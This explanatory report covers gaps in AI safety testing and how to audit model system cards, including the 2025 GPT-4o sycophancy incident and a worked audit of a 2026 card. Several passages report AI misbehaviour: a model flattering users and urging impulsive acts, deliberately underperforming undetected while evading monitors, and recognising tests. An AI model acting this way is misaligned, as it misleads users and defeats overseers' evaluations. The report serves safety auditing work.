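Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Developers scored lower on all seven impacts, but the two averages are not quite comparable. An impact that a developer did not mention counted as a zero, while the researchers must have mostly left out impacts that an outside paper did not cover. If they had counted those as zeros too, a paper that described a privacy test in full and covered nothing else would have averaged only 0.43 across the seven impacts (3 ÷ 7), and the outside average could not have reached 2.64. Counting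 omissions as zeros can make developers' average low even when the tests they report score well. If two of ten developers described their privacy tests in full and the other eight never mentioned privacy, the ten would average 0.6 on privacy, although both reported tests earned a 3.

The 0.77 figure may also be too high for reports published at release. Weighting the paper's quarterly averages for those reports by the number of models gives 0.56. The 0.77 figure may include reports that developers published later.

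Reporting on bias and environmental cost has declined. The yearly averages below come from the same quarterly figures.

| Year | Models | Bias | Environmental cost | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.71 | 1.12 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

The environmental score fell by 86% between 2022 and 2025. The fall in bias reporting is smaller and less certain, because the score rose to 1.09 in the last quarter of the study, when developers released 11 of the models. Changes in which developers were releasing models could also explain some of the decline, but Reuel and colleagues found declines within individual companies too. Meta reported on bias in detail for its OPT model and the first two versions of Llama, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release. Google's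 and Anthropic's reports showed similar trends.

A developer can report one impact thoroughly and ignore another. Meta's reporting, for example, averaged 2.75 for environmental impact and 0 for labour. Across all developers, only 15 of the 186 release reports covered labour.

These scores measure how completely developers report their tests, not how good the tests are. A badly designed bias test earns a 3 if the developer describes it fully, and a thorough test that the developer keeps private earns a 0. The study also leaves out some of the most severe risks. It reviewed joint reports with outside evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), but excluded them because they covered subjects such as biosecurity, so a developer could do excellent testing for biological weapons risks and still average 0.

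### What developers said about the gaps

In September 2025 the team also interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers, for 45 to 90 minutes each. All had worked directly on building, evaluating or governing models. Unlike counts of benchmarks, their answers provide direct evidence about why some risks go untested.

One interviewee said sensitive content was "easier to formulate and crystallize and measure" once testers had settled on a cultural background, while other impacts were "fairly nebulous and hard to measure". This is almost exactly the explanation that the idea of drift predicts. Another said companies focus on toxic output because they fear it will damage their reputations more than bias or unequal performance would. Either reason would lead companies to focus on sensitive content, so the attention it receives cannot show which matters more.

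Many developers published figures on their environmental impact in 2022, but few did in 2025. Difficulty alone is a poor explanation for the drop. Developers can record how much hardware they used and for how long, although converting this into emissions is harder when a computing provider won't disclose where its data centre is. One interviewee said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. Another cited the political climate and said of bias, "it's something we downplay". The same person said that evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation.

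Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps in privacy and labour reporting to a lack of reliable methods. This explanation is plausible for labour, because testing a model cannot reveal what its moderators are paid. It is less convincing for privacy, because Chen and colleagues' automated researchers had three public benchmarks of privacy violations to work with.

The unflattering answers are probably more trustworthy, because it is more comfortable to excuse a gap by saying that a subject is hard to measure than by saying that the results might look bad. But the sample was small, with ten people, few of them from outside Europe and North America, and some described other companies' practices as well as their own. The interviews show that ease of measurement, reputation and law all influence what developers test and report, but not how much each contributes.

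Outsiders can fill only some of these gaps. They can test a released model for bias, but they need the developer's records to study the model's energy use or how the developer treats its workers. They also test popular models most, so a little-known model may have little outside scrutiny and no detailed report from its developer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can also miss a risk they know about. On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In response, the company changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

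The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update had gone through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | What OpenAI learned |
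|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to talk to | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing specific about sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

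OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no release test tracked it. The company was also researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not made that work part of its release process. Although its testers felt vaguely uneasy about an update to the model, all the other results were good, and OpenAI released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

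The user trial was a weak safeguard against this failure because it judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used in training. OpenAI acknowledges that such feedback can favour agreeable answers, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well in the trial.

An auditor could have found this gap without an outside list of risks. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so comparing each of its rules with the release tests would have shown that this one had no test. Public sycophancy tests also existed, including a benchmark in a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues. But that benchmark checks whether a model repeats the user's preferred answer, so it might have missed a model that encouraged someone to act on impulse.

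A sycophancy test might not have stopped the release either. OpenAI already had tests of hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. An auditor should therefore ask whether a test exists and what happens when a model does badly on it.

### The tests OpenAI added

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to treating problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement.

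OpenAI listed less sycophancy among GPT-5's main advances in the model's system card, released that August. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) added benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported that an update had cut undesirable responses to people in distress by 65–80%.

Related tests now appear regularly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes emotional reliance as one of six test categories for users under 18, and has a section on mental health tests in which simulated users try to draw out bad responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, adds a section on a benchmark called MentalHealthBench.

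These tests cover some of the most serious consequences of sycophancy, but a model could respond well to a user in crisis and still praise a terrible business plan. Sycophancy does not appear in any heading in the first nine sections of the GPT-6 Astra card. OpenAI may test for it under a broader heading, so an auditor should ask whether OpenAI still runs the release test it promised in 2025 and whether a poor result can still block a launch.

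### How to audit a release

The audit begins with the model and works back to the tests behind it.

1. Record the exact model, version and date, and save a copy of every document. OpenAI changed the GPT-6 Astra card on three dates in the month of its release, once to correct health scores that a misconfigured test had produced.
2. Gather the system card, its appendices and later additions, the developer's announcements, and any reports by outside evaluators.
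3. Choose at least one outside list of risks, and add the developer's own published rules.
4. Sort the card's headings under the list. Then search the full text for every category that has no match, using several words for each.
5. Mark each category as having results, mentioned without results, or absent. A statement that the developer trained the model to behave well counts only as a mention.
6. For each result, record which safeguards were switched on, whether the developer trained the model on similar material, and whether a bad result could block the release.
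7. List any tests that fit no category.
8. Ask the developer about every blank. It may not have tested the risk, or it may have tested it without publishing anything.

The sixth step matters because test conditions can differ within a single card. OpenAI ran its main content tests on GPT-6 Astra without system-level safeguards, but ran its under-18 tests with the protections for teenagers on. The emotional reliance score from the under-18 tests therefore does not measure how the model treats adults. OpenAI took half of its fixed set of jailbreak prompts from an automated attacker that had supplied no training data, which makes the results better evidence about unfamiliar attacks.

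Dropping a test from one card to the next doesn't always leave a gap. OpenAI dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models scored too high for the results to be informative, but the card still reports other prompt injection tests introduced with GPT-5.6.

### An audit of the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI published the card on 3 September 2026. The table sorts the card's tests under the four systemic risks in the EU Code and the seven social impacts in Reuel and colleagues' study. This sorting is preliminary and based on the card's summary, its sections on content, jailbreaks and prompt injection, and the headings of its first nine sections.

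| Category | Status | What the card contains |
|---|---|---|
| **EU systemic risks** | | |
| CBRN | Results for part of the risk | Refusal of jailbreak prompts about biological threats |
| Loss of control | Results | Tests of obeying restrictions, deceiving users and evading monitors |
| Cyberattack | Results | A finding that the model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, and refusal of jailbreak prompts |
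| Harmful manipulation | No heading | |
| **Social impacts** | | |
| Bias | No heading | |
| Sensitive content | Results | Tests on subjects such as sexual content, self-harm and violence |
| Unequal performance | No heading | |
| Environmental cost | No heading | |
| Privacy | Mentioned without results | Data filtering to reduce personal information |
| Financial cost | Mentioned without results | "Significant compute cost" of monitoring, without a figure |
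| Data and moderation labour | No heading | |

Four of the eleven categories have results, two have only a mention and five have no heading. OpenAI may still have tested a category that has no heading, so the full text is worth searching. Its content benchmarks combine several kinds of request, some of which could involve bias or personal data. The count also depends on how an auditor labels the tests. For example, the card includes tests of whether the model takes more access than it needs in a simulated workplace. If an auditor also labeled those as privacy tests, privacy would move from "mentioned" to partly covered.

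OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November for the next models in the series, divides its capability assessments into three tracked categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. These categories do not include manipulation or radiological and nuclear threats.

Testing for manipulation is possible, because another developer does it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September 2026, reports how well a version of the model with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. This version did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. The card also covers bias, election integrity and political even-handedness. By comparing system cards, an auditor can tell whether a gap is limited to one company's reporting or exists across the industry.

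Several of OpenAI's tests, including those on hallucination, health advice and emotional reliance, fit none of the eleven categories. Sycophancy is on neither list, so an auditor using only these two lists in April 2025 would have missed the gap that led to the GPT-4o failure. The procedure therefore adds the developer's own rules and records tests that fit none of the categories.

An entry of "Results" in the table also doesn't mean the evidence is adequate. On loss of control, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. But it found that, when told to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected. Six days after publication, the company expanded the card's discussion of limitations to explain that seeing no failures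 does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

The problem seems to be growing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the November card, highlights OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. If they do, similar scores would mean that safety had got worse. This is one commentator's inference, but it is a good reason to check how often a model recognised a test before accepting its score.

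### What public benchmarks alone would have shown

In Prandi and colleagues' count of six public benchmarks, manipulation looked by far the best covered of the four EU risks and loss of control the worst. Coverage in the GPT-6 Astra card is almost the opposite. Its sections on alignment and monitoring run from page 20 to page 70, with about 12 of those pages on evading monitors, and manipulation has no heading. Page counts don't measure quality, and the benchmark count for manipulation was inflated. Even so, an auditor who assumed that those benchmarks reflected OpenAI's testing would have been wrong about both risks.

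Checking public benchmarks and release reports together separates four situations.

| Public benchmark? | Test in the card? | Example | What public benchmarks alone suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Prompt injection | Covered, which is correct |
| Yes | No heading | Bias | Covered, though the card may contain no result |
| No | Yes | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's internal coding tasks | A gap, though the developer has tested it |
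| No | No heading | Working conditions of content moderators | A gap, which is correct |

The third situation requires the most trust, because outsiders cannot rerun a test built from a company's private data. An auditor can still record who ran each test. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI includes results from UK AISI on alignment and monitoring, and from Apollo Research on alignment. It also worked with the security company Gray Swan on prompt injection. OpenAI names no outside evaluator in the headings for its content tests, so an auditor should list those results as OpenAI's own until someone else has checked them.

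## Deciding which gaps to fill and keeping the new tests honest

An audit usually finds more gaps than a developer can fill, and some are not worth filling. A simple way to rank them is to multiply three estimates:

priority = likelihood of the harm × its severity × shortfall in present testing

The shortfall is the share of the risk that existing tests miss. It is 0% if they cover every important part and 100% if there are no tests.

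### Ranking with ranges

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides likelihoods for the 24 subdomains in MIT's list. In late 2025, the researchers asked 272 experts how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody added new safeguards. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons.

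The table combines three of these likelihoods with invented figures for severity and shortfall. Severity is a multiple of the catastrophe threshold. Each cell gives a best estimate and then a range.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Shortfall | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 3 (1–10) | 30% (20–50%) | 19 (3–138) |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 2 (1–3) | 90% (80–100%) | 32 (10–74) |
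| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 1.5 (1–2) | 60% (40–80%) | 12 (4–29) |

The best estimates put concentration of power first, but all three priority ranges overlap. To see which estimates matter, an auditor can vary one input across its range while holding the others at their best estimates. Only two of the nine inputs, both severity estimates, change the order. Weapons and cyberattacks move to the top if their severity is above about 5.1 and to the bottom if it is below about 1.8. Concentration of power drops to second if its severity is below about 1.2. Better severity estimates would therefore do more to settle this ranking than another survey about likelihood.

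The likelihood ranges are too narrow because they show only how precisely the survey measured the experts' average opinion, which could itself be far from the truth. The wording of a question also affects how risks rank. Overreliance on AI came eighth when the experts chose their top three concerns, but 20th when they rated severity.

### An early use of the rule

An informal proposal on an online forum ranked more than 30 risks in this way to decide which benchmarks researchers should build next. It took rough probabilities and severities from a French AI safety centre and scored existing tests of each risk from 0 to 10. It then multiplied each risk's expected severity by 10 minus that score.

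Social media echo chambers came first with 225 points, compared with 90 for loss of control over AI. Loss of control had the higher expected severity (30 against 22.5), but the writers gave its tests 7 out of 10 and those for echo chambers 0. They based the 7 on a single piece of work by Anthropic, which they described as one of the only papers on the subject. If they had given the loss of control tests a 2, that risk would have scored 240 and come first.

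The severity scale had no units either. AI-caused suffering on a massive scale scored 200, only ten times as much as widespread online misinformation. Such a compressed scale will push rare catastrophes down the list. The writers acknowledged that their judgement of the benchmarks was subjective, so the ranking is best read as a demonstration of the method.

The rule also leaves out whether anyone could build a useful test. The forum proposal labelled concentration of power "unassessable" and still gave it one of the highest scores. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which ranks areas of security work, also accounts for difficulty. Experts scored the importance of each area, seven others judged how hard progress would be, and the organisers combined the two into a measure of cost-effectiveness. An auditor could likewise set aside the gaps that no benchmark can fill, then divide each remaining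 gap's priority score by the cost of a good test. If a test for weapons cost four times as much as one for false information, false information would come first in the table above, with 12 points per unit of cost against 5 for weapons.

### How often people make a request

Part of the likelihood can come from data. Yu and colleagues' formula, which weights failures by how often people make each type of request, is:

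failures per query = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

The paper's main table gives Claude 3 Haiku refusal rates of 84.8% for sexual content and 80.6% for violence and extremism, but an appendix covering 20 models reverses the two figures, so the results need correcting.

| Type of request | Share of real queries | Failures per query as printed | Recomputed from the main table | Recomputed from the appendix |
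|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 0.00007 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 0.0115 | 0.0015 | 0.0012 |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 0.0012 | 0.0090 | 0.0115 |

The last column is probably right, because the appendix's refusal rates also fit the formula for the other models. The main table seems to have swapped the two categories' refusal rates and results. If so, about one query in 87 would produce a failure on sexual content, instead of the one in 110 that the main table's refusal rate implies, and about one in 830 would produce a failure on violence.

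The calculation assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses benchmark questions. The shares come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot interactions, and its users may not be typical. Yu and colleagues therefore present the results as order-of-magnitude estimates.

### Why frequency misranks rare catastrophes

Suppose a chatbot answers a billion queries a year. At the corrected rate, it would fail 11.5 million times on sexual content. If each failure did $1 of damage, the total would be $11.5 million. Suppose also that one query in ten million seeks serious help with a biological weapon, and that the model gives such help 1% of the time, which is one failure a year. If that failure had a one in 1,000 chance of leading to an attack that cost $100 billion, the expected damage would be $100 million. A ranking by frequency would put sexual content first,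 even though the expected damage from the weapon failure is almost nine times as high.

Data on real conversations may miss rare requests. A type of request that occurs once in ten million conversations is about 90% likely to be missing from a dataset the size of WildChat. The formula would then give it a frequency of zero, whatever the model's refusal rate.

Information about severity has to come from another source, and few benchmarks provide it. Of the 36 benchmarks in the review that distinguish degrees of severity, 22 base those distinctions on their authors' judgement or a language model's labels, or don't explain them.

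Yu and colleagues use a copyright example to show how to add severity. They imagine a platform that receives about 3.65 million queries a year. They estimate that 1% of these are relevant attempts to get around the model's safeguards, 0.6% of those attempts succeed, and 0.2% of the successes lead to a legal claim. With typical damages of $31,591 per claim, the expected cost is about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000.

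That figure is the middle of the awards on a logarithmic scale, and a few very large awards make the average much higher. If the awards follow a lognormal distribution with the spread the paper reports, the average is about 13 times the typical award, and the expected cost rises to roughly $180,000. An auditor who estimates severity from a typical case can therefore badly underestimate a risk, even with the right frequencies.

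### The case for leaving some gaps open

A bad test can be worse than none. Suppose a team thinks a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and its test passes 95% of safe models and 90% of dangerous ones. A pass lowers that chance only to 19%, but the safety report now shows a pass instead of a blank.

Readers may not notice how little such a result means. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, built a public dashboard that scores models on the four systemic risks in the EU Code, and designed it to show the assumptions behind the scores. In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what the scores represented, but only 10 said they understood what they did not. The sample was small, and because users rated their own understanding, the number who actually understood may be lower.

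Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, offer four criteria for whether a test is informative enough to require. It should be realistic, sensitive enough to detect changes in the model, specific to the risk, and scientifically rigorous. They also compare a test's burden with that of other tests, and recommend starting with cheap ones. For example, HonestCyberEval points a model towards the lines of code that contain a security flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, so the developer may not need to run CyberGym, a more realistic and expensive test. A model that succeeds still needs the harder test, because the hints made its task much easier. Leaving a gap in the expensive tests can therefore be reasonable if the model has clearly failed the cheap one.

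Some tests, such as detailed questions about biological weapons, could spread dangerous knowledge if published. Even a list of prompts that got past a model's safeguards would help attackers until the developer fixed the problem. Testers can keep such material private, which makes outside checks harder, or test a harmless skill that uses similar methods, which may be a poor proxy for the dangerous one.

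Other risks need market data, long-term studies of users or expert judgement instead of a benchmark.

### Keeping open gaps in the decision

The main objection to leaving a gap open is that decision-makers tend to overlook risks that aren't measured. BP's managers had warnings about explosions at Texas City, but concentrated on the injuries they counted. Similarly, a manager who sees nine scores and a footnote about an untested risk will probably discuss the scores rather than the footnote.

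A safety report can reduce this danger by listing untested risks in the same table as the scores. The entries below are examples.

| Risk | Why there is no benchmark | Evidence to use instead | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | It is a property of markets and governments | Market shares, contracts and ownership | Every year |
| Emotional dependence | It develops over months | A study of consenting users | When the study reports |
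| Help with pathogen design | Public questions could help attackers | Private tests by biosecurity experts | Before every release |

Each entry should also give the risk's estimated likelihood and severity, so that readers can challenge the decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer only 25% for how it prioritised risks, partly because the developer had not published these estimates for the risks it set aside. For the highest-priority gaps, a developer could also require a named executive to accept the risk in writing before release, so that the executive has to discuss the gap.

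### How coverage becomes a target

Once people judge developers by coverage, developers have a reason to add a few easy questions to every empty category. Doing so raises the count of covered risks but tells people little about the newly covered ones.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), China's national standard for generative AI services, shows how a careful rule can still allow this. It lists 31 safety risks and describes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each of 17 risks and 20 for each of the other 14. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and 90% of the model's answers must be safe.

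The pass mark applies to all the questions together. Suppose a bank has 2,000 questions, with 20 on each of the 14 smaller risks. A model could fail every question on nine of those risks, answer everything else safely and still score 91% on the whole bank. It would pass about 95% of tests made by drawing 1,000 of those questions at random. The standard also tests separately whether models refuse harmful questions, with a stricter pass mark of 95%, but that test only has to cover the 17 larger risks. A developer could therefore meet the minimum number of questions in every category and pass with a model that is unsafe in nine of them.

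### Minimum depth

The minimum number of questions should depend on what the result needs to show. By the more exact form of the rule of three, a model with no failures on 20 questions could still fail up to 14% of similar questions, at 95% confidence. With 50 questions the limit is 6%, and with 1,000 it is 0.3%. These limits are well supported as long as the questions are varied, so they would not apply to a thousand rewordings of one question.

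*AILuminate* (2025) describes a chatbot benchmark with 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards. Some prompts imitate naive users and others imitate users who know a few tricks, but none imitates an expert attacker, and every test is a single message. The minimum should therefore apply to each important part of a risk, not only to the category as a whole, as in the grading scheme for thin categories.

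### Hidden questions

AILuminate's organisers draw two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool. Developers can practise on one, while the other stays confidential and determines the grades. The organisers also hold prompts in reserve to replace any that developers may have overfitted to.

The best evidence for keeping test questions hidden comes from outside safety. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, cites a finding that several families of models did up to 13% worse on a private version of a public arithmetic test than on the original. *NitiBench+* itself has a public set, a hidden set and a reserve. Scores on the hidden set stayed within 0.07 points of scores on the full benchmark for all 13 models tested, so hiding questions need not make a test less representative.

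Keeping a test secret limits outside checks and leaves other ways to cheat. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) points out that a developer can still choose favourable test conditions or publish only its good results. The paper proposes fixing the conditions, freezing the models before anyone sees the questions, and releasing everything afterwards.

### Changing questions

New questions make it harder to prepare for a test and can reveal weaknesses that old ones miss. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated new safety prompts from reports of real incidents, then ranked 24 models on those prompts and on a fixed set of safety tests. The two rankings were practically uncorrelated (−0.016).

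Most of that disagreement came from what the fixed set measured. That set combined seven tests of whether models refuse harmful requests with two of whether their output contains harmful language. When Deniz and colleagues used only the seven refusal tests, the correlation rose to 0.67. So the near-zero figure is better evidence against averaging different kinds of test than against using old questions.

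Their results for Google's Gemma 3 models are more useful. The smallest model gave safe responses to 93.8% of the new prompts and the largest to 85.5%, a gap of 8.3 points. On the fixed tests, where almost every model scores near the top, the gap was 1.1 points. But the method selects prompts on which models disagree, which tends to widen such gaps.

Emmerson and colleagues tested 18 models on 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks. They reworded each question in four ways and placed it in a realistic scenario. When they counted only the worst response to each question, scores fell by between 14 and 37 points. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a model that failed at random on 10% of attempts would average 90 but would pass all five versions of a question only 59% of the time. The drop therefore doesn't show that particular wordings caused the failures, though it still matters if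 an attacker can try five times. A human checker also judged that only 83% of the rewritten questions tested the same harm as the originals.

Changing a benchmark's questions makes it difficult to compare this year's model with last year's. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends combining a stable set of "anchor" questions with hidden ones that testers refresh. If scores on the anchors hold steady but scores on the new questions fall, the new questions may be harder, or the model may have been trained on the anchors. Testers can run an older model on the new questions to help tell which.

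### Random scenarios

Random selection keeps testers from choosing the easiest cases and developers from preparing only for the cases they expect. If IIHS had randomly chosen which side of each car to crash, manufacturers would have had little reason to strengthen only the driver's side.

However, a simple random draw can miss small categories. In the Chinese example, a risk with 20 questions in the bank would supply only about ten of the 1,000 in the test. An auditor should fix the number of questions for each category before drawing at random within it. The auditor can vary setting, language and conversation length in the same way. The draw cannot cover a risk that has no scenarios in the pool.

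### The weakest category

An average can hide a serious weakness. The table gives results from Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard, where 100 is safest.

| Company | Average of four risks | Weakest risk |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 59.6 | 41.4 (manipulation) |
| Z.ai | 59.3 | 48.1 (manipulation) |
| Google | 50.9 | 37.4 (manipulation) |
| Alibaba | 48.3 | 39.1 (manipulation) |

xAI is slightly ahead of Z.ai on average but almost seven points behind on its weakest risk. Google and Alibaba also change places. A buyer worried about manipulation would learn more from the last column than from the average.

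There is good evidence that category scores contain information the average loses. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found that benchmarks can agree closely about models overall and still disagree within a category of harm. But a low score can also come from a fault in the test. Manipulation was the weakest risk for seven of the nine companies on the dashboard, and manipulation questions were also the most likely to test a different harm after being rewritten. The lowest score also tends to come from a category with few questions by chance. Reports should therefore give the number of questions and the margin of error next to the weakest score.

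AILuminate publishes a grade for each hazard as well as an overall grade. The overall grade pools all the responses, so it can hide a high rate of unsafe answers on one hazard. A model that gave unsafe answers to 12% of prompts about one hazard and none about the other 11 would have the same overall rate, 1%, as a model that gave unsafe answers to 1% of prompts about every hazard.

### Lists of untested risks and repeat audits

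Yu and colleagues found that most safety benchmarks do not state what they leave out. AILuminate's documentation, however, states that the benchmark does not test for bias, inaccurate medical advice or expert attackers, and describes some hazards, such as environmental impact, as "untestable". Auditors can use such a list to find gaps directly. It seems less likely to change how the public reads a score, because many users of Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard were unsure of the dashboard's limits.

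Even an accurate audit goes out of date as models gain new abilities and permissions. The Chinese standard calls for monthly updates to the question bank and a new safety assessment after every important change to a model, but it gives no results showing that this schedule catches more problems. A reasonable starting point is to repeat the audit before each major release, whenever an agent gets new permissions, and at least once a year.

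The auditor should measure coverage against the old list of risks as well as any new one. Suppose coverage falls from 20 of 24 categories to 20 of 30 because the new list has six more risks. The developer has not dropped any tests, but a report that gave only the percentages, 83% and 67%, would make it look as if it had. Publishing the date each gap first appeared would also show which gaps the developer keeps postponing.
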